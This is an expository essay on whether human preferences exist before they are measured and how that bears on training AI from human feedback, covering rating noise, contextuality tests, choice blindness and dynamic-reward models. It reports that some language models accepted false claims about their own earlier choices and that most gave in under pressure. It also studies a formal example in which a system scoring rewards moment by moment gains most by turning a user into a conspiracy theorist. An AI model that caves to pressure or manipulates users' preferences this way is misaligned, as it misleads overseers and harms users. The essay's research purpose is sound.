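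Ghafouri and colleagues checked the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Among pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The wording may have caused this difference, but people in PluriHarms did not rate exactly the same prompt twice, so this person might also have given 100 and 0 to the same prompt on different days.

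The inconsistent raters also tended to judge prompts less harmful. People with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Random noise around a shared opinion would not explain why the inconsistent raters gave milder ratings. A developer's choice to treat all raters alike therefore affects what the model learns.

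The remaining raters' verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the link between consistency and severity could arise partly because people near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

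Consistency checks also can't detect raters who understand the question differently but stick to their own interpretations. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each could rate the same answers the same way month after month, but averaging their ratings would still mix judgments of two different qualities. Detecting this requires other methods, such as interviewing raters about what they thought the word meant.

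These checks also cannot detect a bias that is the same every time. If an assistant asks about a good night's rest on Monday and again on Thursday, the traveller may say "quiet" both times because of the wording. They may also remember Monday's answer and repeat it. In choice-blindness experiments, people have defended choices they did not make. A failed check is also ambiguous, because a traveller who says "quiet" on Monday and "lively" on Thursday may have changed their mind.

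### Whether one set of fixed answers could fit

Someone could pass all of these checks on each question separately and still have no fixed set of answers to all of them. Suppose an assistant can offer travellers a quieter room, a restaurant dinner and a taxi from the station, but asks each traveller about only two of these extras, picked at random. Half of travellers say yes to each extra, whichever other one the assistant mentions, so the answers about dinner alone give no sign that the context matters. But for every pair, 80% of travellers accept exactly one of the two extras, perhaps because they feel one treat is enough.

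Could each traveller have arrived with a fixed yes or no for all three extras? With three answers and only two possible values, at least one pair of answers must agree. Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and multiply the answers in each pair, so that the product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. For a traveller who gives the same answer to all three, the products add up to 3. For any other traveller, one pair agrees and two pairs disagree, so they add up to −1. No traveller's total can be lower than this, so the average can't be either. If A, B and C are the three answers and E stands for the average,

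E[AB] + E[BC] + E[CA] ≥ −1

Here each average product is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the three averages sum to −1.8. Fixed answers cannot produce that sum, even if they differ from traveller to traveller.

The size of the violation gives a minimum share of travellers who are affected. A traveller whose answers depend on the pair can have a total as low as −3, which happens when the answers disagree every time. If 60% of travellers were at −1 and 40% at −3, the average would be −1.8. At least 40% of travellers must therefore have an answer that depends on which other extra the assistant mentions, but the data do not show which travellers these are.

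The same limit applies if the researcher swaps the coding of yes and no for any one question, which gives three more inequalities. If the data satisfy all four, and the percentage of yes answers to each question stays the same whichever question it is paired with, some set of fixed answers can reproduce the data. Physicists use inequalities of this kind to test whether particles have fixed properties before anyone measures them. Jones (2019), in *Relating Causal and Probabilistic Approaches to Contextuality*, restates the general result for causal models. It covers hidden states with any number of dimensions, provided that the state determines each answer and the context does not affect it. The test is therefore much broader than the earlier one for a single latent factor, which a preference could fail just by having two components.

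The assistant has to split the questions among different travellers. If it asked everyone about all three extras at once and recorded one answer to each, the inequality would hold automatically, because any three answers include a pair that agrees. It also has to pick the pairs at random, because if it asked each traveller only about two extras on which their fixed answers differed, every pair would disagree and the sum would be −3.

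### Allowing for the effect of the other question

In real experiments, the percentage of people who give an answer usually changes with the other question. *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (Cervantes and Dzhafarov, 2017) describes an experiment in which people chose an animal and a matching sound. When the sounds were growls and whinnies, 86% chose a tiger over a cat, but only 23% did when the sounds were snorts and meows. The inequality assumes that one variable stands for the animal choice in both cases, which is impossible here because a variable can't have two different distributions.

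The psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov and colleagues deal with this by treating the answer to a question in each context as a separate variable. They first work out how similar the two answers could be, given the percentages. If 70% of travellers say yes to dinner in one context and 50% in another, at least 20% of them must have an answer that depends on context. The researchers then ask whether the relations between answers require even more dependence than this. For three yes-or-no questions asked in pairs, they calculate

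D = S − 1 − Δ

S is the largest possible sum of the three average products after reversing the sign of either one or all three of them. Δ (delta) measures the visible effects of context. Each question has an average answer in each of its two contexts, and Δ is the sum of the differences between those two averages for the three questions.

In the example of the extras, reversing all three signs gives S = 1.8. The yes percentages do not change with context, so Δ is 0 and D is 0.8. Suppose instead that each extra gets 70% yes in one pairing and 50% in the other, while 80% of answers within each pair still disagree. On the scale from −1 to +1, the averages are 0.4 and 0, so Δ is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. D is then −0.4, which means the visible effects of context are large enough to account for the pattern.

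Dzhafarov and colleagues call the answers contextual when D is above zero. Jones proves that any causal model of such data must contain effects of context that partly cancel out. In the original example, mentioning the taxi instead of the quieter room might lead some travellers to refuse dinner and an equal number to accept it. The percentage who say yes would stay at 50%, although many individual answers had changed.

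A D of zero or less is not enough to justify drawing a preference node. If Δ is above zero, the context is changing some people's answers, so procedure invariance has failed. The correction tests only whether context matters more than the percentages show. Fixed answers could lie behind the data only if Δ is zero and the inequalities hold, apart from sampling error.

### Experiments with characters and menus

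Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, applied this kind of analysis to opinion polls, visual illusions, word combinations and several other datasets, and found no contextuality in any of them. Context often affected people's answers, but its visible effects were enough to explain the results.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov then designed an experiment to make S as large as possible. They told people about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's *The Snow Queen*. Gerda and the old Finn woman are kind, while the Snow Queen and the troll are evil. Gerda and the Snow Queen are beautiful, and the other two are unattractive. Each of 1,799 people chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics to match the story. With four questions instead of three, the formula subtracts 2 from S instead of 1. D was 0.28 for all responses and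 0.45 for those that fitted the story, which was the first clear evidence of contextuality in human choices. The design did not guarantee this result, because they calculated that if the average answers had been random, about two-thirds of possible results would not have been contextual.

In *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018) ran six more experiments with 6,192 people. In one, participants advised a fictional woman named Alice, who was ordering two courses and wanted exactly one to be high in calories. One group chose her starter and main course, another her main course and dessert, and a third her dessert and starter. The software rejected any pair that broke Alice's rule, so the two answers always disagreed and S was 3.

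Participants could decide which course should be the rich one. Whichever other course they were choosing, about 35% picked soup over salad and about 65% picked a burger over beans. But 34% chose cake over coffee when the other course was the main, compared with 65% when it was the starter. Δ was therefore about 0.64, nearly all of it from the dessert, and D was 3 − 1 − 0.64 = 1.36. D was above zero in five of the six experiments. In the sixth, which used coloured shapes, the visible effects of context were large enough to make D negative.

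These experiments show that human choices can have this structure, but they are weak evidence about how common it is in people's own preferences. Participants were choosing for Alice, and her rule alone ensured that no fixed choice for each course could fit every pair. A traveller on a budget may follow a similar rule when choosing between a dinner and a taxi. But the extra effect was absent in the older data, where experimenters had not set out to make S large.

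### A fixed preference with answers that change

Even a clear violation does not rule out a preference that exists before the question. Basieva and colleagues give a simple model that fits the menu results exactly. In it, each participant has a fixed inclination for each course, such as soup, burger and cake. If the two inclinations a question asks about satisfy Alice's rule, the participant reports them. If they don't, the participant picks one of the permitted pairs at random. Someone inclined towards soup, burger and cake would recommend soup with beans half the time and salad with a burger the other half. The inclinations never change, but the answer about soup depends on the other course.

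The test therefore rules out fixed answers but not every fixed variable, because a modeller can keep the preference node and add an arrow from the context to the answer. A response function then gives the answer for each combination of preference and question. Jones proves that, for any data, some model of this kind fits. A good fit is therefore evidence for the node only if the modeller has said in advance how context may affect the answers.

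The modeller could also fit the same data with the arrow in a different place. *Context-independent mapping and free choice are equivalent* (Dzhafarov, 2021) compares two kinds of hidden-variable model. In one, the hidden variable has the same distribution whichever questions people face, but an answer may depend on the other question. In the other, each answer depends only on the hidden variable and its own question, but the hidden variable's distribution may change with the questions asked. Dzhafarov proves that the two kinds of model can account for exactly the same data. The modeller therefore cannot tell from answers to different pairs of questions whether mentioning the taxi changed how much the traveller wanted dinner, or only what the traveller said about it.

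## Telling whether a question measured a preference or changed it

If mentioning a taxi changes a traveller's answer about dinner, the answer alone doesn't show whether the traveller now wants something different. The assistant can learn more by asking the same traveller again later without mentioning a taxi. If the first wording affected only the answer, its effect should be gone, whereas a new preference may remain.

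### Asking the same travellers again

In the hotel example, 80% of travellers say "quiet" to the leading question about a good night's rest. Suppose the assistant asks the same travellers the neutral question an hour later. In model (a), the leading question biased only the reports, so 50% now say "quiet". In model (b), it formed a lasting preference, so 80% say "quiet" again. In model (c), the second answer does not depend on the first, and 50% say "quiet".

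Since (a) and (c) give the same total, the assistant also has to compare each traveller's two answers. In (a), 50 of every 100 travellers want quiet and say so both times, 20 say "lively" both times, and 30 switch from "quiet" to "lively", so 70% give matching answers. All travellers give matching answers in (b), and half do so by chance in (c).

| Model | "Quiet" to the later neutral question | Same answer both times | Same answer if both questions are neutral |
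|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed preference, biased report | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| (b) Lasting preference formed by the question | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| (c) Preference formed on arrival | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Single answers could not distinguish these models, but a few hundred pairs of answers would if one question in each pair were the leading one. If the assistant instead asks the neutral question twice and everyone repeats their answer, it can reject (c) but learns nothing about whether the preference existed before the first question.

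The results can mislead even with the leading question. Travellers who remember saying "quiet" may say it again to be consistent, which makes (a) look like (b). Travellers may also form a preference each time someone asks and lose it soon afterwards. Suppose 50 of every 100 would come to want quiet after either question, 30 only after the leading one, and 20 after neither. The three figures would then be 50%, 70% and 100%, as in (a), even though no traveller had a preference before the assistant asked.

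### What a choice reveals about earlier preferences

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since 1956, with a choice in place of the assistant's leading question. Jack Brehm had people rate a set of items, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's rating tended to fall. Researchers call the sum of these two changes the spread. In a study that uses rankings, if the chosen picture rises from seventh place to sixth and the rejected one falls from ninth to eleventh, the spread is three ranks.

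One explanation, cognitive dissonance theory, is that people feel uneasy about the good points of what they rejected and the bad points of what they chose, and change their opinions to reduce this unease. Another, self-perception theory, is that people work out what they like partly by noticing what they choose. Both explanations assume that choosing changes the preference.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argues that people's ratings of chosen and rejected items can spread apart even if choosing doesn't change their preferences. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes an item, and a later choice gives more information about the same preference. Researchers who group people by what they chose are therefore partly grouping them by what they already liked.

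Chen and Risen illustrate this with an experiment on four-year-olds. Each child rated three stickers equally, chose between two of them (A and B), and then chose between the rejected one and the third (C). The experimenters expected children to pick the rejected sticker half the time if the first choice had changed nothing, but children picked it only 37% of the time. However, a child who chooses A over B probably ranks the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and C comes above B in two of those three orders. So even if no child's tastes had changed, the rejected sticker should have won only about a third of the time.

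The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose half of all travellers value the quiet hotel at 7 out of 10 and the lively one at 5, the other half do the reverse, and these values never change. Each rating is one point too high or too low, with equal probability, and 80% of travellers choose the hotel they value more.

Suppose 100 travellers each rated both hotels at 6, but value one at 7 and the other at 5. Eighty choose the hotel they value more, and 20 choose the other. When they all rate the hotels again, the chosen hotel averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, and the rejected one averages 5.4. The average ratings now differ by 1.2 points, although nobody's preference has changed.

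Chen and Risen believed they had proved that the spread is always positive under conditions like these. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the proof wrongly assumes a person's second ratings will on average be as far apart as the first. Travellers who happened to rate the hotels at 8 and 4 will give second ratings that average 7 and 5, so the gap shrinks from four points to two. The spread averages −2 for the 80% who choose the hotel they value more and +2 for the rest, which gives an overall average of −1.2. If the first ratings are two points apart, the average spread is zero.

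Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the false spread is positive when the first ratings are equal. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) had already found this by simulating people with fixed preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still think the older experiments are informative, because a purely statistical effect should sometimes have produced negative spreads, and researchers almost always reported positive ones. But dissonance experiments usually offer people items they rated about equally, and the false spread is most likely to be positive for such items. Journals may also have been less willing to publish negative spreads.

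### Moving the choice to the end

Chen and Risen's remedy was to have some people choose only after they had rated everything twice. A choice at the end reveals as much about people's preferences as one in the middle, but can't have affected the second rating. In the two-hotel example, if choosing had no effect, travellers who rated both hotels at 6 would show a spread of 1.2 in either order. If choosing added half a point, the spread would be 1.7 with the choice in the middle and 1.2 with the choice at the end, and the difference would be the effect of choosing.

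In one experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had placed seventh and ninth in the first ranking. Among students who chose between the two rankings, the chosen print rose and the rejected print fell by a combined average of 2.20 ranks. The average was 1.75 for those who chose after both rankings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An older method of analysis would have found a significant effect in the same data. It excludes students who chose their lower-ranked print between the rankings, but keeps such students in the comparison group, where researchers ordinarily couldn't identify them.

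Those students made a dozen choices and knew they would receive only one of the prints they chose, so they may have had little reason to rationalize. In the second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94. So about half of the movement did not come from having chosen, and the evidence that choosing caused the rest fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

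Later research has made a stronger case that choosing changes preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the statistical problem, with 2,191 participants in all. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing seems to change how much people say they like things, although many of the older experiments probably exaggerated the effect.

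### Choices that reveal nothing

Researchers can also avoid the problem by using choices that contain no information about preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had 21 people rate how happy they would be on holiday in each of 80 places. The researchers then told participants that the names of two places would flash on a screen too quickly to read, and asked them to pick the left or the right one. In fact the screen showed only strings of symbols. After each choice, two real destinations appeared, usually a pair the participant had rated equally, with a star above the one they had supposedly chosen.

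Participants later rated the starred places higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected places did not change. In two further experiments with 39 people, a computer openly made the choice, and neither rating changed. This suggests that ratings rise only when people believe they made the choice themselves. But the original experiment was small, and the difference between the changes for chosen and rejected places was not quite significant.

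Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a much larger test with real money and no deception. Participants first chose between a lottery, A, and another that was obviously better or obviously worse. The researchers assigned the better or worse alternative at random, and nearly everyone took the better lottery of the two, so the researchers could control who chose A. Participants then chose between A and a new lottery, B, which in the harder pairs involved a real trade-off. Everyone did this for eight pairs. The 298 people who had earlier chosen the A lotteries picked them over B an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 times for the 288 who had earlier rejected them.

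Both results could be right. The lottery's prizes and odds are on the screen, so an earlier choice adds nothing to what a participant knows about it. Someone who chose A because it obviously paid more also has no reason to infer a special fondness for A. A person imagining a week in Greece has to guess much more about what it would be like, and may take an earlier choice as a sign that they would enjoy it. Choosing between two unfamiliar hotels is more like choosing between the holidays than between the lotteries, so an assistant that asks a traveller to pick one should expect the choice to make that hotel a little more attractive to the traveller.

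### Defending a choice one didn't make

Another way to control what people think they chose is to swap the chosen item for a different one. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter usually handed them the photograph they had chosen, but sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one, and then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. After the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

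Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether the swaps affected later choices. Forty people chose between the two faces in each of 15 pairs, and the experimenters swapped the result for three of each person's pairs. Participants detected about a third of the swaps, counting those they mentioned only when interviewed afterwards. They then saw all the pairs again.

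| First choice | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| Not swapped | 93.3% |
| Swapped (all) | 56.6% |
| Swapped and detected | 82.5% |
| Swapped and not detected | 43.8% |

The important comparison is between the first two rows. The last two are harder to interpret because people with stronger preferences may be more likely both to notice a swap and to repeat their choice, even if noticing makes no difference. Chen and Risen found the same problem in older choice experiments, where researchers also sorted people by something that depended on their preferences.

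Looking at a face for longer can make it more appealing, and participants had looked longer at the swapped faces while giving their reasons. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which some people openly received the photograph they had rejected and looked at it for ten seconds. These people repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people whose photographs had been swapped, so longer viewing might explain some of the effect but not all of it.

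The unswapped pairs show why consistent answers are not enough to tell whether a question measured a preference or changed it. A researcher who saw only those pairs would find 93% agreement and might well conclude that people had firm preferences between the faces, even though a false belief about an earlier choice could change many of those preferences.

### Swapped choices among AI annotators

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people making the kind of comparisons that developers use to train AI models on human feedback. Fifty online workers each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. The workers missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

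One worker chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon. The worker praised this answer as specific and accurate.

Wu had language models classify the justifications according to which response each one described, and then checked the results by hand.

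| Type of justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response the worker had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu argues that context shapes annotators' preferences in ways that training methods don't detect. The swaps alone are fairly weak evidence for this. Wu didn't ask the workers to choose again, so the experiment doesn't show that a swap changed their preferences. Ordinary annotation also involves no swaps, so the platform records the worker's original click. That click may be a good measure of the worker's opinion even if the worker couldn't recognize the choice a moment later.

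Wu also reversed some of the labels in a public dataset to find out how much unreliable labels could harm reward models, which learn to predict human ratings. In the larger of two models, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 33% of the labels were wrong. In the smaller one, it halved at about 16%. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the test data by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked accuracy alone could easily overlook the problem. These results show how harmful unstable labels would be, but we can't infer from the missed swaps how many labels are unstable.

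Using AI judges would not necessarily help. Wu calmly told 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to reconsider, most models nearly always gave in.

### Whether a missed swap means there was no preference

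People might not report a swap because they had no preference to begin with, forgot what they picked, or were too polite to object. These explanations have different implications for a preference node, and a later choice can help tell them apart.

Suppose a traveller clicks on the quiet hotel, the confirmation page shows the lively one, and the traveller explains the choice by saying the bar sounds fun. A week later, the assistant offers the same two hotels. A traveller with no preference would pick at random, with or without a swap. A traveller who prefers the quiet hotel but forgot which one they clicked should choose it again, and so should one who noticed the swap and said nothing. If the swap changed the preference, the traveller should choose the lively hotel more often than travellers whose bookings weren't swapped.

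None of the simple explanations fits the choices between faces. Random picking would not produce 93% agreement for the unswapped pairs. Poor memory or politeness alone would leave agreement just as high for the swapped pairs, where it was 57%. If preferences were constructed, so that people had none until they chose and then formed one for whichever face they believed they had chosen, those who missed a swap should have stuck with the new face about 93% of the time and returned to the original only about 7% of the time. They returned to it 44% of the time. Whatever led to the original choice still had some influence, at least for some people and some pairs.

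Memory probably plays some part. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. Someone with this false memory might pick the same picture again to be consistent, without liking it any better. But in the 2013 experiment, participants also rated every face separately at the end, in random order, which made it harder to be consistent on purpose. They gave the faces they had originally rejected an average of 5.2 out of 10 after a swap and 4.6 without one.

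Sixty-nine justifications from Wu's workers described the response they had originally chosen, even though the page displayed the other one. These workers remembered something about what they chose and what was good about it, so their missed swaps are not evidence that they had no preference. The vague justifications are compatible with any of the explanations.

The evidence is mixed on whether people miss the swaps or notice them and stay quiet out of politeness. Petter Johansson, who led the original experiment, told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the idea that people were just afraid to mention something odd. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* also reports that many people miss swaps even when researchers allow for attention, engagement and social pressure. The 2013 paper describes an eye-tracking study in which people's pupils widened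 when they reported a swap but not when they missed one, as if the missed swaps had not surprised them. But Wu cites later research on pupils suggesting that some people notice without saying so. Nine of Wu's workers never objected during the task, yet described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, or worked out what had happened only when the questionnaire prompted them.

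Johansson and colleagues object to the idea that people who miss a swap had no preference. People also miss about half of the swaps in surveys on prominent moral issues, so the idea would imply, they argue, that half of the Swedish population has no articulated views on those issues. That does sound implausible, but their argument doesn't show that the views are fixed. Someone can care about an issue without having settled on a 7 out of 10 for a particular statement about it.

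### Asking about intentions

In the re-asking test, every traveller has already answered a question, so the test can't detect an effect that all questions share. Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic similarly note that if choosing changed preferences in general, any method of learning preferences from choices could interfere with what it was supposed to measure. To find such effects, researchers need a comparison group of people who aren't asked anything.

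Suppose an assistant asks a random half of travellers, "Do you plan to book the quiet hotel?" and says nothing to the rest. All of them then make their own bookings. A difference in bookings between the groups would show that the question affected their choices, but it might have done so only by prompting people to act on preferences they already had.

Suppose that, without the question, 50 of 100 travellers want a quiet hotel, 50 want a lively one, and 80% of each group book the hotel they want. The quiet hotel then gets 50 bookings, 40 from travellers who want quiet and 10 from travellers who want the lively hotel. If the question only raises the share who book what they want to 90%, the quiet hotel still gets 50 bookings (45 + 5). If the question instead makes 60 travellers want quiet and leaves the 80% unchanged, the quiet hotel gets 56 bookings (48 + 8).

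The total is a useful guide here only because equal numbers of travellers wanted each hotel. If 70% had wanted quiet from the start, the improvement from 80% to 90% would have raised quiet bookings from 62 to 66 without changing anyone's preference.

### How long a constructed preference lasts

Whether these effects matter to the assistant depends on how long they last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to imagine they were looking for a job and to rate features such as a short commute or a cubicle from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two offers. One had a private office and an 18-minute commute but a low salary and little holiday. The other had a higher salary and better holidays but a cubicle and a 35-minute commute.

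Immediately after choosing, students rated the good features of their chosen job more highly than before and minded its bad features less. Their ratings of the rejected job moved the other way. A week later, the ratings were back to about where they started. In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices and rated the features again within 15 minutes. By then, the ratings had returned to their starting level for three of the four groups of choosers, but not for those who chose the better-paid job with the cubicle.

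Simon and colleagues also sorted people by what they chose, which can create the statistical problem that Chen and Risen identified. But if the choices had only revealed fixed preferences that the first ratings measured badly, the gap should have been as wide in the last ratings as in the middle ones. Instead it widened and then closed, and it isn't obvious what besides a change in preferences could cause that. However, the middle questions named the employers, which might have led students to judge each feature as part of an offer. A passing mood could also have affected both the choice and the ratings that followed it.

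The students already leaned towards the job they later chose, and the decision temporarily strengthened this preference. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people exaggerate weak preferences while deciding than that they invent preferences from nothing. Simon and colleagues suggest that the temporary exaggeration helps people make a difficult choice without committing them to the same priorities next time.

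Other studies have found much longer effects. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people who chose between similar holiday destinations still gave the chosen ones higher ratings three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves. Older findings conflict even over shorter periods. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one experiment in which book ratings stayed changed for the full 30 minutes the researchers tested, and another in which changes in job ratings had disappeared after 90 minutes.

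Simon and colleagues expect changes to last longer when the subject is new to people, or when people keep returning to the decision, like someone who regrets buying a car every time they fill it with petrol. Their students made imaginary choices between jobs and then learned that both jobs were gone, so they had little reason to think about either again. A traveller who has booked an unfamiliar hotel for tonight has more reason to keep the decision in mind, but the experiments didn't test anyone in quite that position.

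For the hotel assistant, the preference has to last until the traveller is in bed. If the leading question makes 80 of 100 travellers want quiet at six o'clock, but 30 of them want a lively hotel again by ten, the average value of the bookings falls from the 0.92 of model (b) to the 0.62 of model (a). The assistant could test for this by asking one random group the neutral question a few minutes after the leading question, and another group at ten o'clock. If 80% of the first group but only 50% of the second said "quiet", that would suggest the preference had faded, though the first group might also be repeating answers they remembered giving. The ten o'clock answers would be the better guide to whether the booking was right.

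## Redrawing the diagram when a single fixed node fails

Suppose a leading question makes a traveller want quiet at six o'clock, but the effect has worn off by ten. A diagram with one fixed preference node must be wrong about at least one of those times. A modeller can redraw the node in at least four ways, and test results help show which fits.

| What to draw | What it can represent | Test result that calls for it | Main cost |
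|---|---|---|---|
| A node for each moment | Preferences that change over time | Answers agree within a session but differ between sessions | Someone has to supply a starting value and decide which moment counts |
| A node for each context | Preferences that depend on the situation | Answers differ between contexts but repeat within each one | The data must cover every kind of person in every context |
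| Separate nodes for beliefs, tastes and salient considerations | Preferences that can change for different reasons | Two ways of producing the same preference have different later effects | Choices alone seldom separate the parts |
| A response function | Preferences that form in response to a question | Answers depend on the wording, and each wording gets the same answer again on later occasions | Some people have no single preference to aim at |

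### A node for each moment

The obvious way to represent a changing preference is to draw it once for each moment, with an arrow from each version to the next. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this idea into a formal model. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts over a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the world moves to its next state, and a reward function scores what happened. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, also lets the reward function change. It consists of:

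- S, the set of possible states s
- A, the set of possible actions a
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ
- a transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each next state and next reward parameter
- a reward function R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for each θ in Θ

In the office-supplies game, θ stays at 0.52 whatever the robot does, but in a DR-MDP, θ can change at every step, and the agent's actions can affect how it changes.

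In one example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His two outlooks score the system's actions differently:

| Bob's outlook | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

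Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob would give at the time of each action. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. With more than two steps, the system does best by showing Bob conspiracy theories every time, even though he strongly opposes this at first.

The result depends on whose scores count. If we score all three steps by Bob's original outlook, showing the theories totals −300 and doing nothing totals 30. If we score them by the conspiracy theorist's outlook, showing the theories totals 300 and doing nothing totals −300.

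Carroll and colleagues explain why the modeller can't avoid this choice by making θ part of the state, so that a single reward function takes both s and θ as inputs. The most natural version scores each action by the θ of that moment, which is the rule that favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Any other version needs someone to decide which θ to use for scoring which action. The researchers prove that one can always rewrite a DR-MDP as an ordinary Markov decision process, if necessary by recording the whole history in the state, but the proof assumes that someone has already made this decision.

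In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She dislikes nudges when tired, but exercise makes her energetic, and once energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least be tempted to let the trainer nudge Diana. No rule based only on the scores and transitions could produce both results, because they are the same in the two cases.

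A DR-MDP also needs a starting value, θ₀. This is a problem for model (b) of the hotel booking, in which the question forms the traveller's preference. If the modeller starts half of the travellers at "quiet" and half at "lively", the leading question appears to change the minds of 30 in every 100, although those 30 had not yet made up their minds. The modeller could add a third value, "undecided", from which the question moves people to one of the others. That describes the process correctly, but the model still needs a reward function for undecided travellers. Giving both hotels a score of zero would make these travellers indifferent, which is itself a preference. An indifferent traveller would take whichever hotel was a dollar cheaper, but an undecided one might still want to think about it.

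### Telling change from noise

Carroll and colleagues assume that the modeller already knows the possible reward functions and how they change. To learn these from real people, they suggest pooling data from many individuals, assuming that different people can share the same state of mind and that these states change in the same way for everyone. But the modeller must first work out which differences between a person's answers are changes of preference.

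*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard this is. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including number of dependent children and years on the waiting list. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each session. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognize them.

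On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers argue that this was not just random noise, because people were less consistent when a comparison was difficult for them, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide. The finding about difficulty is weak evidence, though, because noise around a fixed preference would also produce it. Under the usual choice formula, someone who picks their less-valued option 6% of the time would pick it about 20% of the time if the options were half as far apart in value.

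The effect of time is better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions across sessions. The models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12). Pure noise wouldn't make them disagree more as time passed.

The researchers then split people at the median by how consistently they answered the repeated comparisons and by how well their models agreed from one session to the next. 147 people were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For this group, errors also became more common as more questions passed since training, and the increase was significant for three of the four training sessions.

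It is still unclear how a developer should respond to these changes. People whose answers were stable relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, in which case a developer should probably prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered most to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices seldom reveal why an individual changed, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

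Repeating questions within a session can help separate changes in preference from random reporting errors. Suppose travellers report the wrong hotel 10% of the time, at random. If a traveller's preference stays the same, two answers disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), whether the questions come ten minutes or ten days apart. If 20% of travellers change their preference between sessions, answers from different sessions disagree about 31% of the time (0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 82%), while those from the same session still disagree 18% of the time. This gap would justify a separate node for each session, though a passing mood that lasts a whole session would produce the same gap.

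### A node for each context

Some preferences vary with context but do not change over time. For example, a traveller may prefer to stay somewhere quiet for work and somewhere lively on holiday. The modeller can draw two nodes, one for each purpose, and both can have fixed values. They could equally well draw one node with an arrow from the purpose of the trip.

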